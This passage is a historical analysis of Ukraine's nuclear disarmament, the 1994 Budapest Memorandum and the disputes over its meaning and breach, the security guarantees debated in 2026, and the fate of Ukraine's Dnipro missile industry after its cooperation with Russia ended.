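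Compensation for the tactical warheads was harder to settle because they had already gone to Russia in 1992. At the London meeting Russia refused to supply fuel in exchange for them. Talbott then suggested canceling part of Ukraine's debt for Russian natural gas, which he put at $1.5–2 billion. He pointed out that Russia was unlikely to collect much of this money. In February 1994 Russia and Ukraine agreed to cancel $400–520 million, or about $160,000–210,000 for each of some 2,500 warheads. The real cost to Russia was lower, since it was giving up a doubtful debt.

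The National Security Archive's *The Budapest Memorandum 1994 After 30 Years* concludes that Ukraine bargained hard for a trade in its own interest. This seems right about the uranium. Belarus and Kazakhstan had agreed to disarm without such a trade, and the Trilateral Statement recognized that they too should receive compensation for the uranium in their warheads.

### The last warheads leave

At the same meeting in February 1994, Ukraine and Russia agreed on monthly schedules for warheads and fuel. Russia also allowed Ukrainian experts to watch the dismantling, a concession its military considered almost unprecedented. On 3 February the Rada ratified START again, by 260 votes to 3 and without its earlier conditions, but did not agree to join the NPT.

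Kuchma defeated Kravchuk in the presidential election that July and assured Clinton that Ukraine would carry out the agreement. On 2 August he visited the missile division at Pervomaisk and said he meant to keep the 46 SS-24s and arm them with conventional warheads. He may have wanted to save Ukraine's missile industry or to gain more from Washington, but Ukraine never carried out the plan.

On 16 November 1994 the Rada voted 301 to 8 to join the NPT, but its resolution still described Ukraine as the owner of the weapons. American and British lawyers were willing to interpret the resolution as accession by a non-nuclear state, but Russia rejected it as unclear. Nobody expected the deputies to vote again, so Ukraine attached a diplomatic note stating that it was joining as a non-nuclear-weapon state. Negotiators finished the note's wording only hours before the ceremony in Budapest on 5 December,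 where Ukraine also received its security assurances and START entered into force.

The trains ran with only minor delays until May 1996, when a dispute over the debt relief for the tactical warheads nearly stopped the final shipments. The two governments settled it, and the last two trains left for Russia on 31 May, a day before the deadline in Kravchuk's letter.

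## The Budapest Memorandum: what was promised and what followed

On 5 December 1994, during a summit of the Conference on Security and Cooperation in Europe (CSCE) in Budapest, Leonid Kuchma, Boris Yeltsin, Bill Clinton and the British prime minister, John Major, signed a memorandum on Ukraine's security. Under the Trilateral Statement, Ukraine was already receiving fuel, debt relief and dismantling aid in return for its warheads. Ukraine had also demanded protection once the weapons were gone, and the memorandum addressed that demand. According to Budjeryn's *Promises undelivered* (EPIK, 2026), the signing went largely unnoticed outside Ukraine and the circle of negotiators. The memorandum became famous in 2014, when Russia seized Crimea.

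### The six clauses

The preamble to the *Memorandum on security assurances in connection with Ukraine’s accession to the Treaty* (United Nations, 1994) welcomes Ukraine's accession to the NPT and notes its commitment to eliminate all nuclear weapons on its territory. Russia, Britain and the United States make the commitments in clauses 1 to 5, and all four signatories make the one in clause 6. *Constructive Ambiguity of the Budapest Memorandum at 28* (Soldatenko, 2023) traces most of these commitments to earlier documents.

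| Clause | Commitment | Earlier source |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Respect Ukraine's independence, sovereignty and existing borders | Helsinki Final Act of 1975, but with new wording on borders |
| 2 | Refrain from the threat or use of force against Ukraine, except in self-defense or otherwise under the UN Charter | UN Charter, Article 2(4) |
| 3 | Refrain from economic coercion meant to subordinate Ukraine's sovereign rights to their own interests | Helsinki Final Act |
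| 4 | Seek immediate Security Council action to help Ukraine if it faces aggression with nuclear weapons | Assurances to all non-nuclear NPT members |
| 5 | Not use nuclear weapons against non-nuclear NPT members, unless one attacks them or their allies together with a nuclear state | Assurances to all non-nuclear NPT members |
| 6 | Consult if a question arises about these commitments | None |

Ukraine asked for the words "existing borders" to be included in the memorandum. In the founding agreement of the CIS, Russia had recognized Ukraine's borders only within that association, and it wanted to repeat that limit in Budapest. Ukraine refused because Russia dominated the CIS. The Trilateral Statement had mentioned the existing borders of CSCE members in general, whereas the memorandum named Ukraine. By signing it, Russia accepted without conditions that Crimea was Ukrainian, less than a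 year and a half after its parliament had claimed Sevastopol.

The consultation clause gave Ukraine a way to bring the United States and Britain into a dispute with Russia, but it set no deadline for consultations and no penalty for a signatory that did not take part.

Clause 4 is narrower than many summaries suggest. Pifer, the former American negotiator, writes in CISAC's *Budapest Memorandum Myths* (2024) that the memorandum committed the United States and Britain to seek Security Council assistance for Ukraine, but the clause applies only to aggression involving nuclear weapons. Russia can also veto any Security Council resolution, so the clause gave Ukraine very little protection against Russia, the neighbor that worried it most.

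Belarus and Kazakhstan received nearly identical memoranda on the same day. France and China did not sign any of the three, but each gave Ukraine a separate statement, as The New Voice of Ukraine's *Ukraine kept its word* (2026) notes. China's statement repeated its general pledge not to use or threaten to use nuclear weapons against non-nuclear states and called for the peaceful settlement of disputes. All five nuclear-weapon states had now given Ukraine something in writing, but only the United States, Russia and the United Kingdom had agreed to consult it under clause 6.

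### "Assurances" in English, "guarantees" in Ukrainian

American diplomats avoided the word "guarantee" because it implied a commitment to use military force, like the one the United States had made to its allies. The Clinton administration would not make that commitment to Ukraine, and Pifer doubts that the Senate would have approved it. Russia also opposed strong Western commitments to former Soviet republics.

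The Ukrainian and Russian texts, which have the same legal standing as the English, nevertheless use the ordinary words for "guarantees". Pifer told Averre (2026, *Clinton Trusted Russia on Ukraine. Trump Can’t Make Same Mistake with Putin*) that he had been instructed to make both delegations state for the record that they understood the word in its English sense.

Soldatenko, a Ukrainian lawyer, disputes the common explanation that Ukrainian and Russian do not distinguish the two terms. He says both languages have a closer equivalent of "assurances" (*zapevnennya* and *zavereniya*). The Ukrainian diplomat Serhiy Kyslytsya has called the Ukrainian text a mistranslation, according to The New Voice of Ukraine. An accident seems unlikely, because the Russian text has the same word and the diplomats had discussed it in advance. Soldatenko thinks the signatories wanted the ambiguity because Ukraine's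 parliament would probably have rejected "assurances". If so, the Ukrainian negotiators knew what the Americans meant, while the deputies in Kyiv voted on a text that sounded stronger.

Ukrainian officials asked how the United States would respond to a Russian violation. Pifer remembers telling them that "we're not sending the 82nd Airborne", an American parachute division. The Americans promised orally to take a strong interest and to respond, but nobody discussed how.

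Pifer attributes this to neither side foreseeing what Russia would do in 2014 and 2022. Soldatenko (2025), in *Filling the Security Void of the Budapest Memorandum*, disputes this for the Ukrainian side. Ukraine's diplomats had drafted a treaty that provided for consultations on helping Ukraine remove a threat to its borders, and for sanctions on the state responsible. Strobe Talbott had also remarked in 1992 that no country on earth needed security guarantees against Russia more than Ukraine did. The draft treaty suggests that the diplomats understood the danger reasonably well, even if they did not expect a full invasion. They settled for less because Ukraine's economy was collapsing and no country was willing to offer more.

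### The conditions in Ukraine's accession

The Rada tried to make up for the weak text when it voted in November 1994 to join the NPT. Its accession law would take effect only after the nuclear states had given Ukraine security guarantees by signing an "international legal document". Deputies had replaced the word "memorandum" with this phrase because some of them complained that a memorandum meant "we sat, chatted, and that's it."

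They also declared that Ukraine would regard any threat or use of force against it by a nuclear state as an extraordinary event jeopardizing its supreme interests. This wording comes from Article 10 of the NPT, which allows a member to withdraw if such events are related to the subject of the treaty. Ukraine had therefore announced in advance that a Russian attack would entitle it to withdraw.

The Rada's declaration preserved a legal way out of the treaty. Soldatenko considers this right clear-cut while the war lasts, but warns that Ukraine could lose it after a ceasefire. In October 2024, President Volodymyr Zelensky said that Ukraine would have either nuclear weapons or membership in an alliance, but he soon explained that it had no plans to build a bomb. Fabian Hoffmann, a defense researcher at the University of Oslo, says in the Kyiv Independent's *30 years ago today, Ukraine traded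 nuclear arms for security assurances* (2024) that Ukraine has no plants for enriching uranium or separating plutonium and would need months or years to build them. International inspectors would notice the construction, and Russia would have a strong reason to strike first.

### The argument over legal force

Whether the memorandum is a treaty or a political agreement depends largely on what the signatories intended, and the evidence of their intent conflicts. The text does not state its legal status, although states usually specify this when they want to avoid doubt.

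Soldatenko has made the fullest case that it could be binding. He argues that the signatories kept the question open on purpose and that international courts have treated similar documents as treaties:

- The Ukrainian text "enters into force upon signature", a phrase that the International Court of Justice regarded as a sign of a binding agreement in *Somalia v. Kenya*. The English and Russian texts have the softer "will become applicable".
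- In *Qatar v. Bahrain*, five months before the Budapest summit, the same court held that the minutes of a meeting bound two states because they listed commitments.
- Ukraine registered the memorandum with the United Nations as a treaty on 2 October 2014, and neither the United States nor Britain publicly objected.

The UN secretariat says registration does not turn a document into a treaty if it was not one already. But the court in *Somalia v. Kenya* gave some weight to a long absence of objections.

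On the other side, Pifer recalls that State Department lawyers chose the English wording carefully so that it would express only political commitments. Robert Lawless, a law professor at West Point, goes further, calling the memorandum a set of unilateral commitments rather than an agreement. He takes the repeated use of "reaffirm" as evidence that the signatories created no new obligations. Soldatenko's argument that it is an agreement is convincing, since all four states undertake to consult in clause 6 and the preamble links the commitments to Ukraine's disarmament. However, an agreement need not be legally binding. Budjeryn and the political scientist Andreas Umland describe the memorandum as "not a ratified, legally binding treaty", and E-International Relations' *Signed, Sealed and Irrelevant* presents their description as the consensus among scholars of international relations.

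American statements on whether the memorandums are binding have varied with the occasion. In April 2013 Belarus complained that US sanctions violated the ban on economic coercion in its own memorandum. The US embassy in Minsk replied that the document was "not legally binding", though the United States took its political commitments seriously. A year later, after Russia had entered Crimea, the United States and Britain joined Ukraine in stating that the Ukrainian memorandum set out the "obligations" of its signatories. Antony Blinken, as secretary of state, later avoided a reporter's direct question about legal obligations and said only that the United States stood behind the support expressed in the memorandum. Ukraine has not been consistent either. Its parliament called the commitments "political obligations" in 2010, when it was asking for something stronger.

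Soldatenko argues that if the memorandum is not a legal document, the Rada's condition was never met and Ukraine's consent to the NPT may have been defective. This seems the weaker part of his case, because Ukraine accepted the memorandum as sufficient in December 1994, deposited its accession papers the same day and has acted as a member of the NPT ever since.

Whether the memorandum was legally binding matters less than the length of the debate suggests. The UN Charter already prohibited Russia from attacking Ukraine, regardless of the memorandum's status. A binding memorandum would have added legal duties to consult and to refrain from economic coercion, but no duty to fight for Ukraine. Russia also broke a 1997 friendship treaty, ratified by both parliaments, in which it and Ukraine recognized each other's borders.

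### Tuzla and the gas disputes

The consultation clause seems to have worked once. In autumn 2003 Russia began building a causeway toward Tuzla, a small Ukrainian island between Crimea and the Russian coast. Ukraine invoked the memorandum, and Ukrainian, Russian and American diplomats held informal consultations. Oleksandr Chalyi, a former senior Ukrainian diplomat, credits these talks with helping to resolve the crisis. Russia had not yet committed to taking the island by force, so it could stop without losing much.

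The gas disputes tested the ban on economic coercion. In late 2005 the Russian state company Gazprom demanded that Ukraine pay $230 per thousand cubic meters of gas, up from $50, and on 1 January 2006 it cut off supplies for three days. In January 2009 another dispute over prices and debts interrupted deliveries for almost three weeks, including those through Ukraine to the rest of Europe.

Russia called these commercial disputes, with some justification. Ukraine was paying far less than western European customers and had run up debts. The clause prohibits economic pressure only if it is meant to subordinate Ukraine's sovereign rights to another state's interests. But the steep price demand came a year after the Orange Revolution brought a pro-Western president to power, and Belarus, which was on better terms with Moscow, went on paying about $47. These facts suggest a political motive but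 do not prove one. Because the clause depends on motive and has no procedure for establishing it, a state that controls an important supply can apply considerable pressure and still deny a breach.

On 4 December 2009, the day before START expired, the United States and Russia jointly confirmed that the assurances in the Budapest memoranda, including the promise to respect Ukraine's borders, would remain in force. Russia annexed Crimea little more than four years later.

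### Crimea in 2014 and the invasion of 2022

Russian troops took control of Crimea in late February and March 2014. Ukraine called for consultations, and the American, British and Ukrainian foreign ministers met in Paris on 5 March. Sergey Lavrov, the Russian foreign minister, was also in Paris but declined to attend. On 15 March Russia vetoed a Security Council resolution on Crimea. On 27 March the General Assembly passed a resolution that affirmed Ukraine's territorial integrity and cited the memorandum, by 100 votes to 11 with 58 abstentions. Russia then armed and directed militias in eastern Ukraine and secretly sent its own soldiers to fight beside them.

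The United States and Britain imposed sanctions and gave Ukraine training, money and supplies, according to Aberystwyth University's *Ukraine peace deal will hinge on security guarantees* (2025). The Trump administration later sold Ukraine anti-tank missile launchers, but none of these measures reversed the annexation.

On 19 February 2022, with Russian forces massed on Ukraine's borders, Zelensky announced in Munich that Ukraine was again requesting consultations under the memorandum. He warned that if they failed, Ukraine would have reason to doubt the whole settlement of 1994. Russia invaded five days later. Zelensky says the calls for consultations went unanswered before and after the invasion. But Western support grew rapidly, and Pifer puts American military and financial aid at well over $100 billion in less than three years.

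The memorandum did not oblige the United States or Britain to defend Ukraine, so its text does not support the view of many Ukrainians that these two countries broke their word too. Their record is weakest on the duty to consult, as no four-way meeting took place after 2014, mainly because Russia refused. Pifer argues that the aid also honored the oral promise to respond, though he thinks Washington should have given more.

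It is harder to know how much of the aid resulted from the memorandum. Some American politicians cite it, including Senator Ted Cruz, who has spoken of a "formal obligation to support Ukraine". But Poland, Germany and the Nordic countries, which never signed it, also sent large amounts of aid. They clearly had other reasons, mostly their own security, and so did the United States.

### Russia's defenses

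Russia has never withdrawn from the memorandum. It has given several reasons why its actions did not breach it, some of which contradict each other.

Russian officials have called the memorandum a "political declaration" that created no new obligations under international law. But they have also acknowledged that it belonged to "a package of political agreements that impose obligations", so Russia broke a promise even by its own description. Its use of force against Ukraine was illegal under the UN Charter whatever the memorandum's legal status.

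Clauses 1 to 3 of the memorandum cover borders, the threat or use of force, and economic pressure, and none of them mentions nuclear weapons. Russian Foreign Minister Sergei Lavrov nevertheless said in January 2016 that Russia's only obligation under the memorandum was not to use nuclear weapons against Ukraine.

In March 2014, after protests had driven President Viktor Yanukovych from office, Vladimir Putin argued that a revolution had created a new state in Ukraine, with which Russia had signed no binding documents. But a change of government, even an unconstitutional one, does not end a state's treaties. Russia was badly placed to argue otherwise, because it had claimed the Soviet seat on the Security Council as the continuation of the Soviet Union, despite a much greater upheaval.

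In April 2014 the Russian foreign ministry argued that Crimea had left by choice, and that Russia had never promised to make part of Ukraine's population stay in the country against its will. But Russia had promised not to use force against Ukraine, and its troops controlled the peninsula when Crimeans voted.

**Russia claimed self-defense.** Clause 2 allows the use of weapons in self-defense, and Putin invoked that right under the UN Charter on 24 February 2022. This argument fits the text better than the others, but Ukraine had not attacked Russia. Putin also claimed to be helping two breakaway republics in eastern Ukraine, which Russia had recognized as states three days earlier. Both lay inside the borders Russia had promised to respect.

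Russian officials also cite NATO's enlargement. Evgeny Buzhinsky, a retired general who worked on treaties at the Russian defense ministry, told Averre that Russia did not want NATO to encircle it. But the memorandum neither required Ukraine to stay neutral nor limited the help other states could give it.

Russia has not used nuclear weapons in the war, so it has kept that part of clause 5. But the clause makes an exception for attacks by a non-nuclear state allied or associated with a nuclear one. In November 2024 Putin approved a new nuclear doctrine that treats aggression by a non-nuclear state that a nuclear state supports as a joint attack. Russia could try to apply this to Ukraine, which uses American, British and French weapons.

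### The guarantees under discussion in late 2026

Ukraine now cites the memorandum mainly as an example of what it will not accept again. On the anniversary in 2025, the foreign minister, Andrii Sybiha, called it a piece of paper synonymous with "a failed security arrangement", according to RBC-Ukraine's *'Ukraine no longer trusts empty promises'* (2025). In a statement on 5 December 2026, carried in Ukrinform's *МЗС* (2026), his ministry accused Russia of doing everything it had promised not to do and noted that Russia had struck Kyiv with ballistic missiles that day. Clinton wrote the same day that the Ukrainians had kept their word and had "every right to expect the rest of us to keep ours." In 2023 he had said he regretted persuading Ukraine to give up the weapons.

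The current American offer became public on 19 November 2026 in Berlin. Jared Kushner, President Donald Trump's son-in-law and envoy, said Trump was open to a guarantee modeled on Article 5 of the NATO treaty and that Russia was "comfortable" with it. The New Voice of Ukraine's *Trump team’s NATO-style Ukraine security proposal raises cautious hopes in Europe* (2026) reported that neither claim had been confirmed, and one Russian official dismissed the idea. According to Lawfare, Steve Witkoff, the other American envoy, had made a similar claim after the Alaska summit of August 2025, announcing that Russia had accepted "Article 5-like protection".

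Article 5 treats an attack on one NATO member as an attack on all, but each ally decides what action is necessary. Reports of the draft terms suggest a similar freedom. The University of Maryland's *Ukrainian Security Guarantees Are Dangerous and Counterproductive*, which opposes such guarantees, describes a legally binding pledge to take measures to restore peace "subject to national procedures". The table compares the terms reported at different stages of the talks with the 1994 terms.

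| | Budapest, 1994 | Guarantee under discussion, 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|
| Name | "Assurances" in English, "guarantees" in Ukrainian and Russian | "Article 5-like" guarantees |
| Duty if Russia attacks | Consult; go to the Security Council if the aggression is nuclear | Take measures to restore peace, subject to national procedures |
| Peacetime support | None | Arms for Ukraine; American-led monitoring of the peace |
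| Troops in Ukraine | None | A European-led force with American support; no US troops |
| Approval | Signature by four leaders | US Congress, Trump and reportedly Russia |
| State of the text | Applicable since signature | No final agreement |

A vote in Congress would be an improvement, because the American and British legislatures never ratified the memorandum, but the other conditions could undo it. h.ua's *США запропонували складний процес затвердження гарантій безпеки для України* (2026) reports a warning from the Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, that the approval process could delay or prevent the guarantee. Russia would have to agree, and so would the parties to a wider settlement on European security. Trump would also have to conclude that nobody was likely to invoke the guarantee. A successful guarantee goes unused because it deters attack, but requiring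 the president to expect this before granting one would let him refuse it when the danger was greatest.

White & Case (2026), a law firm, compares NATO's Article 5 with the less demanding treaties that the United States signed with Pacific allies in the 1950s, which require members to consult, and to act only if an attack endangers their own peace and safety. The firm prefers American cooperation with Israel as a model for commitments to Ukraine because it would make arms deliveries more regular. Ukraine could check those deliveries every year, whereas it would learn whether an Article 5 pledge was good only after another invasion.

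RAND's *In Ukraine, Is the U.S. Promising Too Much?* (2025) raises a problem that better drafting cannot solve. The United States has already declined to fight for Ukraine, so Putin might not believe a promise to do so next time. If he tested that promise and the United States did not fight, allies in Europe and Asia would also start to doubt American guarantees. Daniel Fried, a former American ambassador, is more hopeful in *The Disconnect in Kushner’s “Article 5-Like” Security Offer for Ukraine* (2026). He thinks the outline of the offer could work but that the administration's actions are undermining it.

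On 21 November Zelensky said he had not yet seen concrete steps in writing. By the end of the month he reported "more specifics", after the first talks in Kyiv with the commander of US European Command on options that the Americans and Europeans had jointly confirmed (Curran, 2026, *Jared Kushner blasted for taking nearly 2 years to brief senate*). Witkoff and Kushner first briefed the Senate Foreign Relations Committee on the Russia–Ukraine peace talks on 1 December (Meduza, 2026, *Witkoff and Kushner brief the Senate on Russia–Ukraine peace talks*).

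Moscow still rejects NATO membership for Ukraine and any foreign troops there. Kuchma, who signed the memorandum, told Averre that a new agreement should specify "exactly who does what, and under precisely what circumstances". A new agreement would probably be harder to sign with that much detail, because ambiguity made the 1994 text possible.

### Exchanging an asset for a promise

By June 1996 Ukraine had no warheads left to withhold, but it needed the other signatories to keep their promises indefinitely. The fuel deal had avoided this problem because fuel and warheads were delivered on matching schedules, so either government could stop if the other did, and Ukraine received its fuel. The signatories could not schedule respect for Ukraine's borders in the same way, and Russia could reconsider its promise once the weapons were gone.

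Kuchma denies that the memorandum was bound to fail. He says he trusted Yeltsin's friendly attitude toward Ukraine and could not have foreseen how Russia would change under Putin. But a promise that depends on one leader's goodwill offers little protection over thirty years. Kazakhstan received almost identically worded assurances, and Russia has not invaded it, so the difference lies in what Russia wanted from each country.

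Hoffman concludes in *Assurances Are Not Guarantees* that governments should stop using security assurances like those in the memorandum to persuade countries to give up nuclear weapons. In *Damage Control*, Budjeryn and Umland (2021) argue that the memorandum explicitly linked Ukraine's security to the NPT, so Russia's breach also weakened the case for that treaty. Both arguments are strong when applied to assurances alone, and a country with a usable arsenal would be foolish to trade it for the ones Ukraine received.

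Ukraine could not readily use its arsenal, and it received more than the memorandum in return. Pifer lists a partnership agreement with the European Union in 1994, a strategic partnership with the United States in 1996, a special relationship with NATO in 1997, Western aid, and loans from the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank. He believes a nuclear-armed Ukraine could have had none of this. Some of it might have come anyway after a shorter dispute, but Ukraine urgently needed foreign money in 1994. The historian Anton Liagusha told the Kyiv Independent that giving up the weapons was a mistake because they would still protect Ukraine's sovereignty today. The money, recognition and aid made the exchange defensible at the time, but they did not compensate Ukraine for the loss of Crimea or for the war.

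A similar exchange involving land is now under discussion. American officials recently asked Ukraine whether it would cede all of Donbas, its eastern industrial region, in return for full NATO membership, according to The New Voice of Ukraine. Ukraine has rejected Russia's demand that it leave the region before a ceasefire. If it withdrew, Russia would have the territory at once, and Ukraine would again depend for decades on other governments keeping their word.

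## The missile factories that stayed in Ukraine

The last nuclear warheads left Ukraine in 1996, but the enterprises that had designed and built many Soviet missiles stayed. Ukraine was therefore one of very few countries with an industry that could produce intercontinental missiles. It had no use for new ones, however, and the factories' old customer, the Soviet military, had mostly become the Russian military. Ukraine and Russia kept the industry going together for more than twenty years. Their cooperation collapsed in 2014 and 2015, and Russia now regularly attacks the main factory.

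### What Ukraine received

Pivdenmash, the factory in Dnipro, covers 744 hectares and once employed more than 50,000 people, according to The Irish Times' *Ukrainian arms behemoth crumbles as drone makers rise to wartime challenge*. The Soviet government built it as a vehicle plant at the end of the Second World War. It switched to rockets in 1951, starting with copies of the German V-2, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine’s long-suffering aerospace giants look to Europe to break free*. The city was so important to the arms program that Moscow closed it to foreigners from 1959 to 1987.

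The table draws mostly on NTI's *Ukraine Missile Facilities*, a fact sheet from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American nonprofit.

| Enterprise | Soviet work | Work after 1991 |
|---|---|---|
| Pivdenne, Dnipro | Designed the SS-9, SS-18 and SS-24 missiles and the Zenit space rocket | Space rockets, upkeep of Russia's SS-18s, short-range missiles |
| Pivdenmash, Dnipro | Built the heavy missiles and the space rockets | Space rockets, trolleybuses, wind turbines, farm machinery |
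| Two plants in Pavlohrad | Made solid fuel for the SS-24 and assembled the missile | Dismantled SS-24s and turned their fuel into commercial explosives |
| Khartron, Kharkiv | Designed guidance for the SS-18, the SS-19 and space stations | Guidance for space rockets, control systems for nuclear power stations |

The Soviet government kept its production figures secret, but the deployed missiles give some idea of how important Ukraine's missile industry was. In the Soviet START declaration of September 1990, SS-18s and SS-24s made up 28 percent of the ICBMs and carried 60 percent of the ICBM warheads (3,970 of 6,612).

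Ukraine's share of the industry had large gaps. NTI's *Ukraine Missile Overview* calls it "largely a random collection of former Soviet facilities" that happened to be on Ukrainian land. Ukraine had no space launch site. The Russian company Energomash supplied the Zenit rocket's main engines, and Russia also made the missiles' warheads.

### Why Russia did not contest ownership

Russia hardly disputed that the factories were Ukrainian. The rule on immovable property favored Ukraine, and the NPT, which gave Russia its best argument over the warheads, does not cover missile factories.

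Russia also had little to gain from a quarrel. It could not move the factory, and the people who knew how to run it lived in Dnipro. As long as relations were tolerable, Russia could buy what it needed. The only realistic way for Russians to own the plants was to buy shares, but the Ukrainian government kept the controlling stakes and, according to NTI, canceled several share sales to keep Russian firms out.

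The missile factories were of limited value to Ukraine without orders for missiles. Ukraine was giving up even its newest missiles, the SS-24s, and Russia had its own missile builders develop its first post-Soviet ICBM, the Topol-M. Ukraine could not sell ICBMs to other countries without damaging its reputation, and in 1998 it joined the Missile Technology Control Regime, a group of states that restrict exports of long-range missiles. The workforce at Pivdenne and Pivdenmash fell by almost half between 1991 and 1998. It would have fallen further without foreign contracts, which came to provide nearly 90 percent of the two enterprises' income.

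### Servicing Russia's SS-18s

Russia, meanwhile, owned missiles whose designer was now in a foreign country. According to Starchak (2023), in *Russia's Sarmat Missile Saga Reflects an Industry in Crisis*, each SS-18 had a guaranteed life of fifteen years, so Russia should have retired the whole stock by 2007. The alternative was to have the original designer inspect the missiles and certify them for longer.

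*On the Question of “YUZHMASH” Technology* (Tymchuk, 2014), a Ukrainian account, reports that Pivdenmash worked to extend the life of the newest SS-18s to as much as 25 years under a contract with the Russian defense ministry that ran from 2003 to 2012. Pivdenne issued a finding every year on how long the missiles and their launch systems would last. In 2013 Russia signed an addendum that raised the limit to 30 years and ran until 25 December 2017.

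The two governments had signed a formal agreement on this work in Moscow on 21 February 2006, according to Interfax's *Ukraine terminates agreement with Russia on missile system operation*. Starchak and NTI both date the agreement to 2008, but they probably mean the same document, because Putin signed the law ratifying it in February of that year.

Russia needed Ukraine for other missiles too. In 2003 Ukraine's space agency transferred about 30 SS-19s that had never been deployed to Russia. Russia now uses a dozen SS-19s to carry its Avangard hypersonic glide vehicle, and at least some of them probably came from the Ukrainian stock. While the Russian parliament was debating the START II treaty, Pivdenmash reportedly received a Russian inquiry about whether it could start building ICBMs again. According to a Ukrainian news agency cited by NTI, the answer was that it could, at very great expense.

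This dependence worried some people in Moscow well before the war. In February 2009 Sergey Ivanov, then a deputy prime minister, said Russia could be entirely independent of Ukraine once it had rearmed its missile troops and air force with domestic weapons. Russia needed Ukraine for a limited number of old missiles that it could eventually replace, while the Ukrainian factories had no comparable plan for replacing Russia.

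### Dnepr, Zenit and Sea Launch

Kosmotras, a Russian-Ukrainian joint venture, also sold satellite launches on retired SS-18s. An ICBM already has most of what a space rocket needs, and the converted missile, called the Dnepr, could carry satellites weighing up to four tons in total. It flew from Baikonur in Kazakhstan and from Yasny, a missile base in Russia's Orenburg region.

Dvorkin (2015), in *Who Benefits From Ending Russian-Ukrainian Cooperation in the Space and Defense Sectors?*, counts 18 Dnepr launches between April 1999 and November 2013, which put 86 satellites into orbit for customers from 19 countries. Dvorkin, a retired Russian major general, writes that the program brought Pivdenmash tens of millions of dollars, and that the plant would have closed long before without its launch business. Besides its share of the fees, Russia gained a supply of parts for the SS-18 missiles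 on duty, because the Dnepr used many of the same parts and kept them in production.

The Zenit, a new rocket, was the basis for a larger venture. In 1995 American, Norwegian, Russian and Ukrainian companies founded Sea Launch to fly it from Odyssey, a floating platform in the Pacific. The launches took place near the equator, where a rocket gets more speed from the earth's rotation and can lift a heavier satellite. Boeing held 40 percent of the company, Russia's Energia 25 percent, Norway's Kvaerner 20 percent and the two Dnipro enterprises 15 percent.

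Pivdenne and Pivdenmash signed a contract in September 2000 to deliver 80 Zenits. Sea Launch needed far fewer. It carried out 36 launches between March 1999 and May 2014, three of which failed. It filed for bankruptcy in 2009 and resumed flights in 2011, after a restructuring that gave Energia control. From then on, a Russian company was both the main customer for Ukraine's best rocket and Ukraine's partner in building it.

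Ukraine tried to find partners elsewhere. Pivdenmash built the first stage of Antares, an American rocket that carried cargo to the International Space Station. NASA agreed to pay the American company Orbital Sciences $1.9 billion for the cargo flights, and Pivdenmash received only part of that, though Dvorkin gives the full sum as the value of the plant's contract. Ukraine and Brazil planned to launch a new rocket, the Tsyklon-4, from Brazil's Alcântara base. They were to split the estimated cost of $180 million equally and recover it after 36 commercial launches. The planned first launch was delayed from 2012 to 2015, and then Brazil withdrew.

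The plant's work on Antares also depended on Russia, because the rocket flew on Russian engines. Pivdenmash's director, Serhiy Voyt, said in 2020 that 70 percent of the plant's space work before 2014 had been in cooperation with Russia.

### The break of 2014 and 2015

After Russia annexed Crimea, Ukraine stopped the military work and Russia stopped the space work. In June 2014 Ukraine's new president, Petro Poroshenko, banned exports of defense technology to Russia. In August the head of Ukraine's security service, Valentyn Nalyvaichenko, said of the SS-18 contracts, "All these contracts have been stopped," as Interfax's *Russian center to service Ukraine-made strategic missiles* reported. But according to press reports that month, some Ukrainian factories were still filling old Russian orders.

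Russia had announced in June that it would do without Ukrainian defense products within two and a half years. It gave a factory in Voronezh an order worth a billion rubles for rocket fuel tanks. In February 2015 it suspended the Dnepr program and said it would buy no more Zenits. The last Dnepr flew from Yasny that March.

Pivdenmash was in trouble before the second announcement. Its staff were reportedly working only three shifts a week even before 2014, and in October 2014 news outlets in both countries described the plant as close to bankruptcy. The plant furloughed thousands of workers after Russia ended the space programs. In 2015 it complained in an open letter to the government that it had received no state orders for missiles in more than six months, and asked permission to sell some of its missile-making machines.

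Dvorkin expected the plant to recover with help from Antares, the Brazilian project and work for the European Space Agency, but it did not. The Brazilian project ended that year, and the full-scale war later cut off both the Ukrainian stages and the Russian engines that Antares needed. In February 2025 Ukraine's parliament passed a law protecting Pivdenmash from bankruptcy until 1 January 2026. Voyt partly blamed the government in Kyiv, which he said took 70 percent of the plant's profit and scared away foreign partners.

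Russia's losses are harder to measure, but they included a cheap, reliable satellite launcher and a share of Sea Launch's business. Dvorkin thought the Russian decision was purely political and against the interests of both countries. His view is persuasive on the satellites, but Ukraine had already stopped servicing the SS-18s by then, and no government would want to rely on a country it was fighting to maintain its heaviest nuclear missiles.

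Russia handed the upkeep of the SS-18s to the Makeyev design bureau in the Urals. Viktor Esin, the retired missile general, predicted in 2014 that Makeyev would be able to maintain them until their service life ended in 2020 or 2021. Starchak calls this arrangement a stopgap, with annual checks of missiles and warheads but no test launches. Russia last test-launched an SS-18 in 2013.

Even so, the missiles are still in service. Sergei Shoigu, as defense minister, had said they would all be gone by 2022, but in 2026 outside analysts counted about 40, able to carry 400 of the roughly 1,090 warheads on Russian ICBMs. Militarnyi's *Avangard or Sarmat* cites an expert who says they have been operating past their extended service life since 2016. Ukraine's refusal to service them left Russia less certain that they would work, though nobody outside the Russian military can say by how much. Kyiv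 formally ended the 2006 agreement only in January 2023, almost nine years after the work stopped.

### Sarmat, the Russian replacement

The SS-18's successor is the RS-28 Sarmat, another very large liquid-fueled ICBM, which can probably carry ten warheads. Russia gave Makeyev the development contract in 2011, before the break. Lair's *Son of Satan, grandson of Scarp* calls Makeyev an odd choice, because the bureau specialized in submarine missiles and had never designed anything so large. But Pivdenne was in Ukraine, and NPOmash, the Russian company that had first proposed the missile, had too many other projects.

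Russia also had to build a chain of suppliers at home. Documents obtained by partners of StateWatch, a Ukrainian research group, show dozens of Russian rocket, chemical and nuclear enterprises working on Sarmat. In one contract, the assembly plant Krasmash agreed to pay a powder factory in Perm more than 956 million rubles (about $12.7 million) for components in 2025.

The known full flight tests have gone badly:

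- On 20 April 2022 the first one succeeded.
- In February 2023 a second apparently failed.
- In September 2024 a missile exploded at Plesetsk in northern Russia and destroyed the test silo.
- On 28 November 2025 a missile, almost certainly a Sarmat, lost its engine seconds after leaving a silo near Yasny that had once launched Dnepr rockets.
- On 12 May 2026 another test from the Yasny area succeeded.

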